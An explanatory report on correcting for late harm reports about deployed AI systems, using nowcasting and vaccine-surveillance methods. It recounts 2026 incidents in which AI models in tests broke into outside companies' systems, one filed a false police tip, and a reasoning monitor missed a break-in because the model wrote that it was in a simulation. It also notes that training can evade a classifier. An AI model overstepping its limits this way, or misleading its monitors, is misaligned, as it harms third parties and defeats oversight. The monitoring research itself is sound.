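# Combining delayed reports of harm from deployed AI systems

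## What harm monitors are and how late they report

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system once people are using it. Developers test a system in controlled settings before they release it, but users then put it to purposes that no test covered. Some of the resulting harm is visible immediately in the text of a conversation, while some appears weeks or months later in a complaint, a hospital file or an insurance claim. A developer that has just released an update therefore has to decide, before all the evidence arrives, whether to offer it to more people, leave it where it is or withdraw it.

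Other fields have dealt with delayed reports for decades. Drug and vaccine regulators judge products on side-effect reports that arrive gradually, epidemiologists estimate the size of an outbreak before laboratories have finished counting cases, and engineers forecast failures in groups of machines while most are still running. Much of the method for combining late reports about AI comes from these fields. AI terminology is less settled, so a few terms need defining before any calculations.

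### The basic quantities

A *harm monitor* is any process, run by anyone, that reports harms linked to a deployed AI system. Examples are the developer's software for scanning conversations, a regulator's incident inbox, and a consumer group that collects complaints. The definition requires a link because a hospital's record of an injury is of no use for judging an AI system until somebody connects the injury to that system.

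A monitor's *delay* is the time between a harm and the monitor's report of it. Its *capture rate* is the share of real harms that it ever reports. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harms could have occurred, such as the number of conversations. The *complete period* is the stretch of past use for which all of a monitor's reports have arrived.

Delay and capture rate are easy to confuse, because on any given day a long delay and a low capture rate both produce few reports. They call for different responses, because waiting will bring in late reports but not reports of harms that a monitor was never going to report.

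Suppose a system handles *n* conversations a day, each conversation has a probability *r* of causing harm, and a monitor has a fixed delay of *d* days and a capture rate *c*. On day *t* after a release the monitor's complete period is *t* − *d* days long, or zero if *t* is smaller than *d*. The number of reports to expect from that period is

*c* × *r* × *n* × (*t* − *d*).

The developer wants to learn *r* and knows, or can try to estimate, the other terms. An error in any of those terms causes an error in the estimate of *r*. For example, if a monitor has a delay of 14 days and the developer divides its reports by all 60 days of use instead of the 46 in the complete period, the estimated harm rate is 23% too low.

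### Behaviour, misuse and outcomes

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories by what it checks: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Sorting monitors by their distance from the conversation is more useful for studying delay, because each step between the system's action and the written record of it adds waiting time.

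The monitors closest to the AI system are those that track the model's behaviour. Most are automated classifiers, programs that read conversations or an AI agent's actions and flag those that match a description of something harmful. They can report with almost no delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that reacts when one of the company's Claude models tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of finished evaluations, where the delay is as long as the company waits before scanning them. Both tools monitor internal testing, but the developer of a public product can also choose to check activity as it happens or afterwards.

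Classifiers are fast, but they have limited information. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, an Anthropic tool for analysing how people use its models, who acknowledge that it cannot determine what a user intended and does not capture the full effects on society. A classifier can flag a wrong drug dose in an answer but cannot detect whether anyone took it. Classifiers also make mistakes about the material they examine. In a later assessment of several break-ins by its models, Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

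Monitors of misuse investigate the people behind the accounts. They connect several accounts to one operator, compare the operator's requests with attacks seen elsewhere, and close the accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's work with companies that have been attacked, on its Gemini models, and on the group's own research. The issue of May 11, 2026 followed one from February, so outside readers get this information in batches about three months apart. That interval is a delay in publishing, and Google's investigators may have known about any single case much earlier.

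Outcome monitors use evidence of harm that has already happened, such as user complaints, incident databases, and the records of hospitals, courts and insurers. These sources lag because a user has to realise that something went wrong, a hospital has to code the visit, and a claimant has to find a lawyer and file. Reliable figures for how long these steps take when an AI system caused the harm are hard to find. There is a little more evidence about capture rates. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people do not report when reporting is a burden or when they do not know that they can. A participant in their workshops expected pop-up surveys to draw answers only from unhappy people. Rao and colleagues also name three public incident collections, run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each incident database applies its own criteria, and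 another participant complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage. If so, a database's capture rate can rise because journalists have become more interested, even when the amount of harm has not changed.

### How late developers have been

Most of the well-documented timelines are from 2026 and come from testing or internal use rather than customers' conversations. They are still the best evidence of how long a developer can go without knowing what its system did.

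In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to reach the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. On July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own research network. Nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face until July 20, when the two companies compared information about stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

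Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, says it detected the attack "earlier this week", which is within five days of the first compromise. But Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. For several days, it could see the harm while the other company held the logs needed to explain it. Neither had a harm monitor in the full sense, because neither had linked the harm to the logs.

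OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on July 5, led OpenAI to take a compromised internal service offline, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Both alerts concerned activity before the Hugging Face intrusion, so they do not count as detections of it. OpenAI nevertheless concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, so an organisation can respond late even when a monitor reports promptly.

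Google's case took longer. Its Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies in May 2026, during a hacking exercise run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July, and that Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

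Anthropic found similar break-ins by reviewing old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on July 23 in response to OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. According to its later assessment, Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, because its search for relevant transcripts had skipped a set of runs that also had internet access. It found those runs in August while assembling material for an outside reviewer, and disclosed the incident in September. In the terms above, Anthropic had got its exposure wrong. The scan covered less use than the company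 believed, so a better scanner would not have helped. A much wider search, over roughly 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The last case had minor consequences, and its dates are unusually well documented. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police account that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the department on October 7. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) also says the police learned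 of it on October 7, two days before Anthropic's public report of October 9. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* instead dates the notification to October 8, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

| Case | Event (2026) | Developer found out | Public disclosure | Delay in noticing | Delay in telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
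| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | 9 days from the first compromise | 1 day |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | September 18 | About 7 to 13 weeks | About 7 to 8 weeks |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September | 6 to 8 months | Under 2 months |
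| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 | 72 days | 11 days |

The delays in the last two columns have different causes and remedies. How long a developer takes to notice harm depends on what it records and how soon anyone reads it. How long it then takes to tell others depends on lawyers, verification, the victims' wishes and the developer's willingness. A developer considering whether to withdraw an update only needs to notice the harm. A regulator, or a hospital that has bought the product, has to wait for the developer to notice and then tell them, so the same monitor has a longer delay for them than for the developer. Noticing took much longer than telling in four of the five cases. In the fifth, Google's, the two may have been about equal.

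These numbers should not be used in a calculation as typical delays. The table can include only incidents that somebody found and made public, which biases it in an unknown direction, and incidents with very long delays are still missing. The discoveries were also connected. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and according to ITmedia, the Haiku tip turned up in an extension of the same review that began in July. The Gemini break-ins came from the same fault at Irregular as other companies' incidents, and the notices about them went out in the same weeks. The events happened from January to July, but all five discoveries came on or after July 20. The transcripts of the Claude incidents existed from the day of each event, but months passed before anyone decided to read them. A developer can shorten this kind of delay by scanning transcripts every night, whereas an insurer cannot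 receive a claim before the claimant files it.

### What the law requires, and from when

Several laws now require developers to report serious harm, so regulators are in a sense harm monitors too. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines in days for reports on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on hiring or access to essential services. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, Article 55 requires only that reports be made "without undue delay", but the accompanying code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that have signed it. In California, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026.

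| Rule | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice (models with systemic risk) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
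| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The Article 73 deadlines have little effect for now because the European Parliament (2026) voted in June 2026 to postpone the obligations on high-risk systems. The final law sets the new dates at December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products that already fall under safety legislation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The same law makes the European Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor where one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, and the Office will receive the serious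 incident reports for such systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The AI Act and the code count from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, and SB 53 from the day the developer discovers it. These legal deadlines therefore don't limit how long a company takes to notice an incident. The false police tip illustrates this, although it was probably too minor to count as a serious incident under any of these rules. A 15-day deadline would have run from September 28 to October 13. Anthropic would have met it by telling the police on October 7 and the public on October 9, even though those dates were 81 and 83 days after the event.

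A company that scans its records every night starts more reporting clocks than one that scans once a year, which creates an incentive to scan less often. Nothing suggests that any developer has held back for this reason, and Anthropic's reviews suggest the opposite. But a regulator that sees only reporting times cannot tell how often a company scans. Legal reports also have a low capture rate by design. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so a thousand people who each lose a little money on bad advice would never appear in these reports.

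### What NIST found missing

If neither the law nor the published cases supply dependable figures for delays, the next place to look is monitoring practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST where Rao and colleagues did their work, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers to find out what monitoring practice lacked. The gaps it identified involve every term in the formula above.

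On exposure, developers often do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that build on them collect that information and pass it back. The problem is worse for models with downloadable weights, because no central party sees their use and nobody can recall them. On capture, participants cited a lack of incentives to report incidents, and the literature cites the lack of a central body to receive them. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be observable in any individual case, so an incident log may miss it. On delay, the document cites research that describes the true labels needed to check a deployed system's output as often late, costly or unavailable. Some measurements need long-term tracking, which few organisations have set up.

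The gaps that matter most for release decisions concern what to do with monitoring data once it has been collected. Participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before somebody acts. They did not know how often to check. One said it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly is found, and OpenAI was in much the same position a year later, on June 27. Another said practitioners ignore the uncertainty in their own monitoring results.

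Rao and colleagues collected opinions, recorded in notes they call near-verbatim, and did not measure how common each gap is. Their literature search closed in June 2025, before the EU's code of practice and SB 53 existed, so the complaint about having nowhere to report has lost some of its force. The complaints about thresholds, frequency and uncertainty still apply, because reporting laws do not address them. These are largely statistical problems that the older fields have long worked on.

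### An invented example

The following invented example uses round numbers to show what a solution has to do.

A company runs an assistant that holds 1 million relevant conversations a day, meaning conversations in which the harm in question could occur. The company knows from long experience that the normal rate is one harm per million relevant conversations, or one a day. It then releases an update to all users and wants to know whether the update has doubled the rate to two harms a day.

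Four monitors watch for the harm. Monitor A is a classifier that scans the conversations, B collects reports from users, C receives reports from hospitals, and D receives insurance claims. The monitors never catch the same harm twice. Sixty days after the release, the company reviews the reports so far.

| Monitor | Delay | Capture rate | Complete period on day 60 | Conversations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
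| A: classifier | 1 day | 30% | 59 days | 59 million |
| B: user reports | 14 days | 10% | 46 days | 46 million |
| C: hospital reports | 45 days | 20% | 15 days | 15 million |
| D: insurance claims | 90 days | 40% | none | none |

The number of complete periods is 60 minus the delay. D's delay is longer than 60 days, so it has no complete periods. It is still in its *blind period*, the time after a release during which a monitor cannot yet report anything about it, and its first full day of coverage arrives on day 91. D also has the highest capture rate of the monitors. On day 60, the company would have no reports from D whether the update was harmless, doubled the harm or multiplied it by ten.

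The four capture rates add up to 100%, so every harm eventually reaches some monitor. This assumption is generous, but it makes the effect of delay easier to see. At the normal rate, 60 harms will have happened by day 60, but the company will have received only about 0.3 × 59 + 0.1 × 46 + 0.2 × 15 = 25.3 reports. If the update has doubled the rate, 120 harms will have happened and the company will have about 50.6 reports. A manager who knows that 60 harms normally happen in 60 days, and who sees 51 reports, will wrongly conclude that the update has made the assistant slightly safer.

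The example is simpler than reality in other ways too. Each delay is a single fixed number, whereas real reports of the same kind can arrive anywhere from hours to years after the harm. The next section deals with this variation. The company in the example also knows its capture rates and its normal harm rate exactly. And because no two monitors catch the same harm, it can add their reports together without counting anything twice. A real company could not do this, because a user might complain, go to hospital and then file a claim, all over the same harm.

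## Correcting each monitor for reports that have not arrived

If a monitor's delay is fixed and known, the correction is to divide the number of reports about the complete period by the use in that period. Suppose the update in the invented example has doubled the harm rate. On day 60 the company can expect 6 reports from monitor C, the hospital source with a 45-day delay and a 20% capture rate. Its complete period covers 15 million conversations, so the estimate is 6 ÷ (0.2 × 15) = 2 harms per million, the correct rate. If the company divides by all 60 million conversations so far, it gets 0.5 per million and concludes that the update has halved the harm rate.

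This mistake always makes a release look safer than it is, especially when the release is new. It multiplies the true rate by (*t* − *d*)/*t*, which for C is 2% on day 46, 25% on day 60 and 88% after a year. A dashboard that shows reports per million conversations for each version will therefore tend to rank the newest version as safest, even if it is no better than the others.

### Delays that vary

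In most monitors, the delay varies from report to report. Some users complain the same evening and others after a month, so the company needs to know what share of reports has usually arrived by a given time after the harm. The standard tool is a reporting triangle, a table with a row for each week in which harm occurred and a column for each week in which reports arrived. The one below shows an invented complaint line, separate from the four monitors, at the end of week 5. For simplicity, every report arrives by the fifth week, counting the week of the harm as the first.

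| Week of harm | Reported in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Reports so far | Share in | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 2 | | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| 3 | | | 9 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| 4 | | | | 7 | 7 | 14 | 70% | 20 |
| 5 | | | | | 8 | 8 | 40% | 20 |

The reports so far fall from 20 to 8 because many reports about recent weeks have not arrived yet. Only 40% of reports arrive within one week, 70% within two and 90% within four. The 8 reports about the latest week therefore imply an eventual total of about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20, which suggests that the harm has not changed. An estimate like this, made before all the reports are in, is called a *nowcast*.

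Of the 76 reports received so far, 40 arrived in the week of the harm, or 53%. This overestimates the true share because recent weeks have not had time to produce their slow reports, a problem statisticians call right truncation. The solution is to calculate each fraction using only weeks that have had enough time to report. Weeks 1 to 4 have had at least two weeks, and 32 of their 56 reports that arrived within two weeks came in the first. Similarly, for weeks 1 to 3, 42 of the 48 reports that arrived within three weeks came within two. For weeks 1 and 2, 32 of the 36 that arrived within four weeks came within three, and for week 1, 18 of the 20 that arrived within five weeks came within four. Multiplying the four fractions gives a share of 40%. The company therefore estimates 20 reports for the latest week, instead of the 15 it would have estimated using 53%.

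The estimate of 20 is also much less certain for week 5 than for week 2. If each week 5 report has a 40% chance of having arrived already, the 8 received so far give a 95% range of 11 to 35 for the final total. For week 2, where 90% have arrived, the range is 18 to 24. One extra report adds 2.5 to the estimate for week 5 but only 1.1 to the estimate for week 2. Both ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the 40% and 90% were exact, but the company estimated those shares from a few dozen reports.

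The company still has to divide these totals by the amount of use. This matters most during a staged release, when the newest weeks have the most conversations but the smallest share of their reports has arrived. Suppose a new version handles 1, 2 and 4 million conversations in its first three weeks. With the shares in the table, the reports received so far are as many as the company would expect from 0.8 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.8 million fully reported conversations. If the company divides them by all 7 million, its harm rate will be 46% too low. With steady use, the same mistake would make it 37% too low.

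### How well nowcasts did in a real outbreak

Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak is a good test of nowcasting because it ended, so statisticians could compare the estimates with the final counts. Contaminated sprouts caused 855 cases of haemolytic-uraemic syndrome (HUS), a serious kidney complication, and almost 3,000 cases of diarrhoea without it. Each hospital's notification went through a local and then a state health department before it reached the national Robert Koch Institute. The median delay was five to six days. *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection, Germany* (Altmann, Wadl and colleagues, 2011) found that reports in this system moved faster than the law required.

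The institute circulated nowcasts among its staff every day. Höhle and an der Heiden later compared several versions of the method in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, using the 658 HUS patients with known hospitalisation dates. For each of 33 days, they estimated the number of hospitalisations on ten recent days, which made 330 nowcasts per method. They left out the newest three days because chance dominated those estimates.

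The simplest version divided the number of reports received by the share expected to have arrived, with a bell-shaped margin of error. The true number fell outside its 95% range 16% of the time, partly because it estimated exactly zero cases, with no uncertainty, for any day that had no reports yet. A Bayesian version treated the reports received as a random draw from an unknown whole number of cases, and its range missed the true number 5% of the time, as it should. The most elaborate version also assumed that cases rise and fall smoothly, and it allowed for a change in delays partway through. Its central estimates were the closest, typically off by about 1.9 patients instead of 2.5, but its ranges were a little too narrow and missed the true number 9% of the time.

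Early in the outbreak, however, the elaborate version did no better than the others, because it extrapolated too far from few data. A developer has similarly few data just after a release, so a simple method with ranges that reflect the uncertainty is probably the better starting point. Nowcasting also cannot start until some reports have arrived. In *Epidemiological and Ecological Characterization of the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Hamburg, Germany*, Tahden, Manitz and colleagues (2016) found that in Hamburg, 99 patients with the infection and 48 with HUS already had symptoms when the local authorities received the first signal of an outbreak.

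### Testing for harm before the data are complete

A developer that wants to test whether harm has increased should leave the observed number of reports alone and scale down the expected number, rather than treat the scaled-up number as a count. Suppose the complaint line normally ends up with 10 reports about each week, of which 4 usually arrive by the end of the week itself. If 8 have arrived by then, the probability of seeing at least that many by chance is about 5%. If the developer instead scales 8 up to 20 and compares it with 10, the probability appears to be 0.3%, because the calculation treats 12 reports that nobody has made as evidence.

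*Near real‐time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring project, corrected for incomplete data when it tracked the safety of flu vaccines in the 2009–10 season. People get flu vaccines within a few months, so a warning that waits for complete data comes too late for most of them. The researchers compared the number of side effects observed after vaccination with the number predicted from past rates. They reduced the predicted number because some people were still within the risk window, the period after a dose when the side effect could appear, and because some hospital data had not arrived.

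Yih (2013) gives an example in slides on the 2013–14 season. Past rates predicted 3.3 events. A quarter of such events appear in inpatient records, 5% of which had arrived, and three quarters appear in emergency records, 60% of which had arrived. The adjusted prediction was 3.3 × (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 1.5 events. If the researchers had seen 3 events at that point, the count would have looked normal compared with the unadjusted prediction, but it would have been twice the adjusted one.

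The alternative to adjusting for missing reports is to wait for them. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 near-real-time vaccine safety systems and found that some delayed their analysis while others adjusted for missing data. Yih, Kulldorff and colleagues used both approaches in *Prospective influenza vaccine safety surveillance using fresh data in the Sentinel System*, which analysed insurance claims from the 2013–14 season. For comparisons with past years, they scaled down the expected number of events to allow for missing claims. They also compared seizures just after vaccination with seizures in the same children two to three weeks later, which removes differences between children. For this comparison, they waited until the data for both periods were at least 85% complete, which took 7 to 13 weeks for emergency visits and 10 to 18 weeks for inpatient stays.

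By March 2014 the comparison with past years had raised a signal for seizures in children aged 6 to 23 months who received the flu vaccine together with a pneumococcal vaccine, based on nine cases, three times the expected number. The self-controlled comparison could not begin until the seventh of ten analyses, after most of the season's vaccine had been given. By the end it had four cases in the two days after vaccination and ten in the later seven-day period. The daily rate was 1.4 times as high in the first period as in the second, well short of a signal. The early signal could have been real, or it could have come from differences between seasons, and Yih and colleagues said it needed further investigation. This suggests that a developer could use the fast comparison to decide whether to pause a release, and the slow one to decide whether the update caused the harm.

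Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, applied the scaled-down expected number to records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. They treated claims as complete once 95% had arrived. Their monthly tests, which used a threshold adjusted for repeated testing, signalled anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) on April 30, 2021 and myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) on September 30, 2021, both before the Korean regulator acted. They found no signal for an intestinal condition included as a check because vaccines do not cause it. The study was retrospective, and the researchers chose anaphylaxis and myocarditis partly because regulators had already linked them to the vaccines. It therefore shows that the method would have been fast enough, but not how many false leads a live system would have produced.

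When past data suggested different speeds of arrival, Jeong and colleagues assumed the faster one. That choice would need rethinking for AI. It raises the expected number of reports, which reduces false alarms but delays real ones. A developer that can easily roll back an update might prefer the slower assumption.

How far the vaccine methods will transfer to AI systems is uncertain. The review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* found no published use of this kind of surveillance for medicines other than vaccines. It attributes this partly to the large number of people who receive vaccines and partly to side effects that appear within a defined window. A popular AI system has more than enough users, but its harms may not appear within a defined window, since a user can act on bad financial or medical advice months after reading it.

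### More harm, more use or more publicity

The methods described so far require knowing how much people use the product. Outsiders who study AI incidents usually don't know, and they rely heavily on news reports, whose number depends on journalists' interest as well as the amount of harm. Two methods published in 2026 are meant to correct for this.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing each type of harm in one of six phases, from no evidenced occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated. The method is to scale up recent counts to allow for reports that have not yet arrived, divide by a measure of use, adjust for media attention where necessary, and then look for lasting changes in the result. The paper tests this on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions within ten days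 and to disclose the miles their cars drive.

News-based counts did badly in that test. Reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories, lagged the events by 170 days on average. Its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the mandatory collision reports, and shifting them by up to six months raised this to 0.20 at best. The phases inferred from the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is probably because the database also includes driver-assistance systems and incidents outside California. But that doesn't easily explain what happened when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023. Its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, while the news-based measure rose, although not by a statistically significant amount, because journalists were covering the suspension.

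For deepfakes there was no mandatory record to compare with. Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the stars programmers gave eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and media attention from Google searches. They multiplied the newest month's count by up to five to allow for late reports. The adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high. In 2025, incidents reached their highest level of about 13 a month while the adjusted risk fell back to near its average, because the measure of use had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether each use had become less harmful, and the data cannot settle this because GitHub stars do not measure how many deepfakes people made. Abraham and colleagues conclude that such models cannot determine a phase on their own and should inform a panel of experts.

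Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ask a narrower question: did harm grow faster or slower than use between two periods? The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what time. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, grades the evidence for each, and declines to answer if it is too weak. There are four possible results besides "unclassifiable":

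| | Use growing | Use shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is US chatbot conversations in which users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that these rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore increased by two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating. With rough allowances for error, they give that result a weight of 59%, against 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

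This result depends heavily on data from OpenAI, which published the share of its users who show signs of suicidal intent and how often successive models responded badly in difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to every chatbot, and multiplied the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's failure rates to estimate how many were harmful. Dividing harm by exposure then returns the same failure rates, so the finding that chatbots became safer per use restates OpenAI's test results and is not independent evidence for them. The example does show that news counts are unreliable for this purpose. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harms in those entries rose from 2 to at least 10,000, mainly because two of the 2025 entries described whole platforms instead of individual cases.

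Developers have a large advantage here because they can count the conversations that each version handles, but they still have to choose which conversations to count. If an update attracts many new users who ask about medicines, total conversations might rise by 10% while conversations that could lead to a medication error double.

### Proxies for outcomes that are still to come

No correction helps a monitor still in its blind period, as monitor D is until day 91. Until then the company can only use a proxy, a quick measurement that it expects to move with the slow outcome. It might track the number of classifier flags, the share of users who mark an answer as bad, or the number of conversations that staff pass to a specialist.

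*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) examines proxies in card-fraud detection, where customers may take weeks to notice a false charge. It describes seven types, including shifts in the model's inputs, shifts in its scores, falling confidence and disagreement between models. Solozobov tested three of them on about 590,000 transactions, introducing artificial changes and withholding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combined proxies detected every change that altered the inputs. They missed changes in which the transactions looked the same but different ones were fraudulent. Without outcomes or further assumptions, no method can tell such a change from no change at all by looking at the inputs.

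The same problem would arise if an updated model gave worse answers to the same questions. A monitor that tracks what users ask would show no change. A classifier applied to the answers might show one, but only if it can detect the new mistakes. Training can also weaken a proxy. If a developer trains the updated model to avoid the classifier's flags, the number of flags may fall because the harmful answers now use different wording.

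The most direct way to check the proxy is to compare it with the outcomes for the same weeks of use, once they arrive. In the invented example, monitor A normally flags three harms for every two that reach monitor C. On day 60 both have complete data for the first 15 days, so at the normal rate the company would expect 4.5 flags and 3 hospital reports. If it finds 4 or 5 flags but 6 hospital reports, harm may have doubled without the classifier detecting the increase. But 6 or more reports would also occur by chance 8% of the time when the true average is 3, so the company could suspect the classifier but not yet conclude that it was missing harms.

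This check is as slow as the outcome it relies on. People can check faster by reading a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. But if only one or two conversations per million involve harm, a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly contain none. The company therefore has to either concentrate the sample on risky subjects or plant harmful conversations and count how many the classifier catches, though planted conversations test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of.

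### How the corrections fail

Every delay correction assumes that reports will arrive with the same delays as before. Publicity or a simpler complaint form can break this assumption within a day. On May 23, 2011, the German authorities asked health departments to pass on suspected HUS cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and delays fell noticeably. In the invented complaint line, suppose a new form raises the share of reports that arrive in the first week from 40% to 60%. Of the 20 reports about an ordinary week, 12 would then arrive in the first week, and a correction that still used the old share would estimate a total of 30. The developer could notice the error a week later, when far fewer further reports arrive than the estimate implied. It should therefore keep its old nowcasts and compare them with later estimates for the same weeks. Repeated downward revisions suggest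 that reports are arriving faster than it assumed, and repeated upward revisions suggest that they are arriving more slowly.

The usual remedy is to estimate the shares from recent weeks only. A shorter window adapts faster but contains fewer reports. Höhle and an der Heiden found that a moving window of 25 days improved their Bayesian nowcasts slightly, and that a model with an explicit change on May 23 did better. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) lets the delays vary over time and by day of the week. Höhle and an der Heiden also warned against judging a method by its results, because near the present, a version that ignored right truncation beat one that corrected for it. Ignoring truncation exaggerated the share of fast reports just as reports were getting faster, so this error cancelled out the error of not accounting for the change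 in delays.

Publicity can also persuade people to report harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves. This raises the capture rate without changing the delay, and the extra reports look just like extra harm. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether reports also rise for the previous version, or for harms that occurred before the release. The update cannot have caused those harms, so a rise in these reports makes publicity the likelier explanation.

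Reports of severe and mild harms may arrive at different speeds, which can make a combined nowcast wrong when the mix changes. Suppose 80% of severe reports and 20% of mild ones arrive in the first week, and a normal week eventually produces 10 severe and 20 mild. Then 40% of all reports arrive in the first week. If an update doubles the mild harms, 16 reports arrive in the first week and the nowcast is 40, but the true total is 50. If it doubles the severe harms instead, the nowcast is 50 and the true total is 40. Separate triangles for severe and mild reports solve this, but each contains fewer reports. Severe reports may also be the slower ones. In Yih's example, 60% of the emergency data had arrived but only 5% of the data on patients admitted to hospital.

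Batches are easier to see. When an organisation enters a month of complaints in one afternoon, the reporting triangle has several empty columns followed by a very full one. The empty columns are dangerous because they look like a quiet period. If a source reports in regular batches, the company can treat the interval between them as part of a fixed delay and wait for the next batch. The recorded dates can also be wrong. Leite, Andrews and Thomas (2017), in *Timeliness of recording in the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD)*, found that software updates and mass transfers of patient records could change the date on which a British medical record appeared to have been entered.

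The triangle doesn't include harms that nobody ever reports. Its shares are fractions of the reports that eventually arrive, so a perfect nowcast of 20 reports is consistent with 20 harms or 2,000. Suppose the update in the invented example doubles the harm and also moves the "report a problem" button into a submenu, which cuts monitor B's capture rate from 10% to 5%. B would receive the same number of reports as before, with the same delays, and every check on the triangle would pass. The company would need evidence from outside B to discover the change, such as a survey that asks a random sample of users whether they were harmed and whether they told anyone.

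## Combining the monitors into one assessment

By day 60 of the invented example, the company has corrected each monitor for its delay. It can compare three counts with the number of reports it would expect at the normal harm rate, but it has nothing yet from monitor D.

| Monitor | Complete period | Expected at the normal rate | Expected if harm has doubled | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: classifier | 59 days | 17.7 | 35.4 | 24 |
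| B: user reports | 46 days | 4.6 | 9.2 | 9 |
| C: hospital reports | 15 days | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
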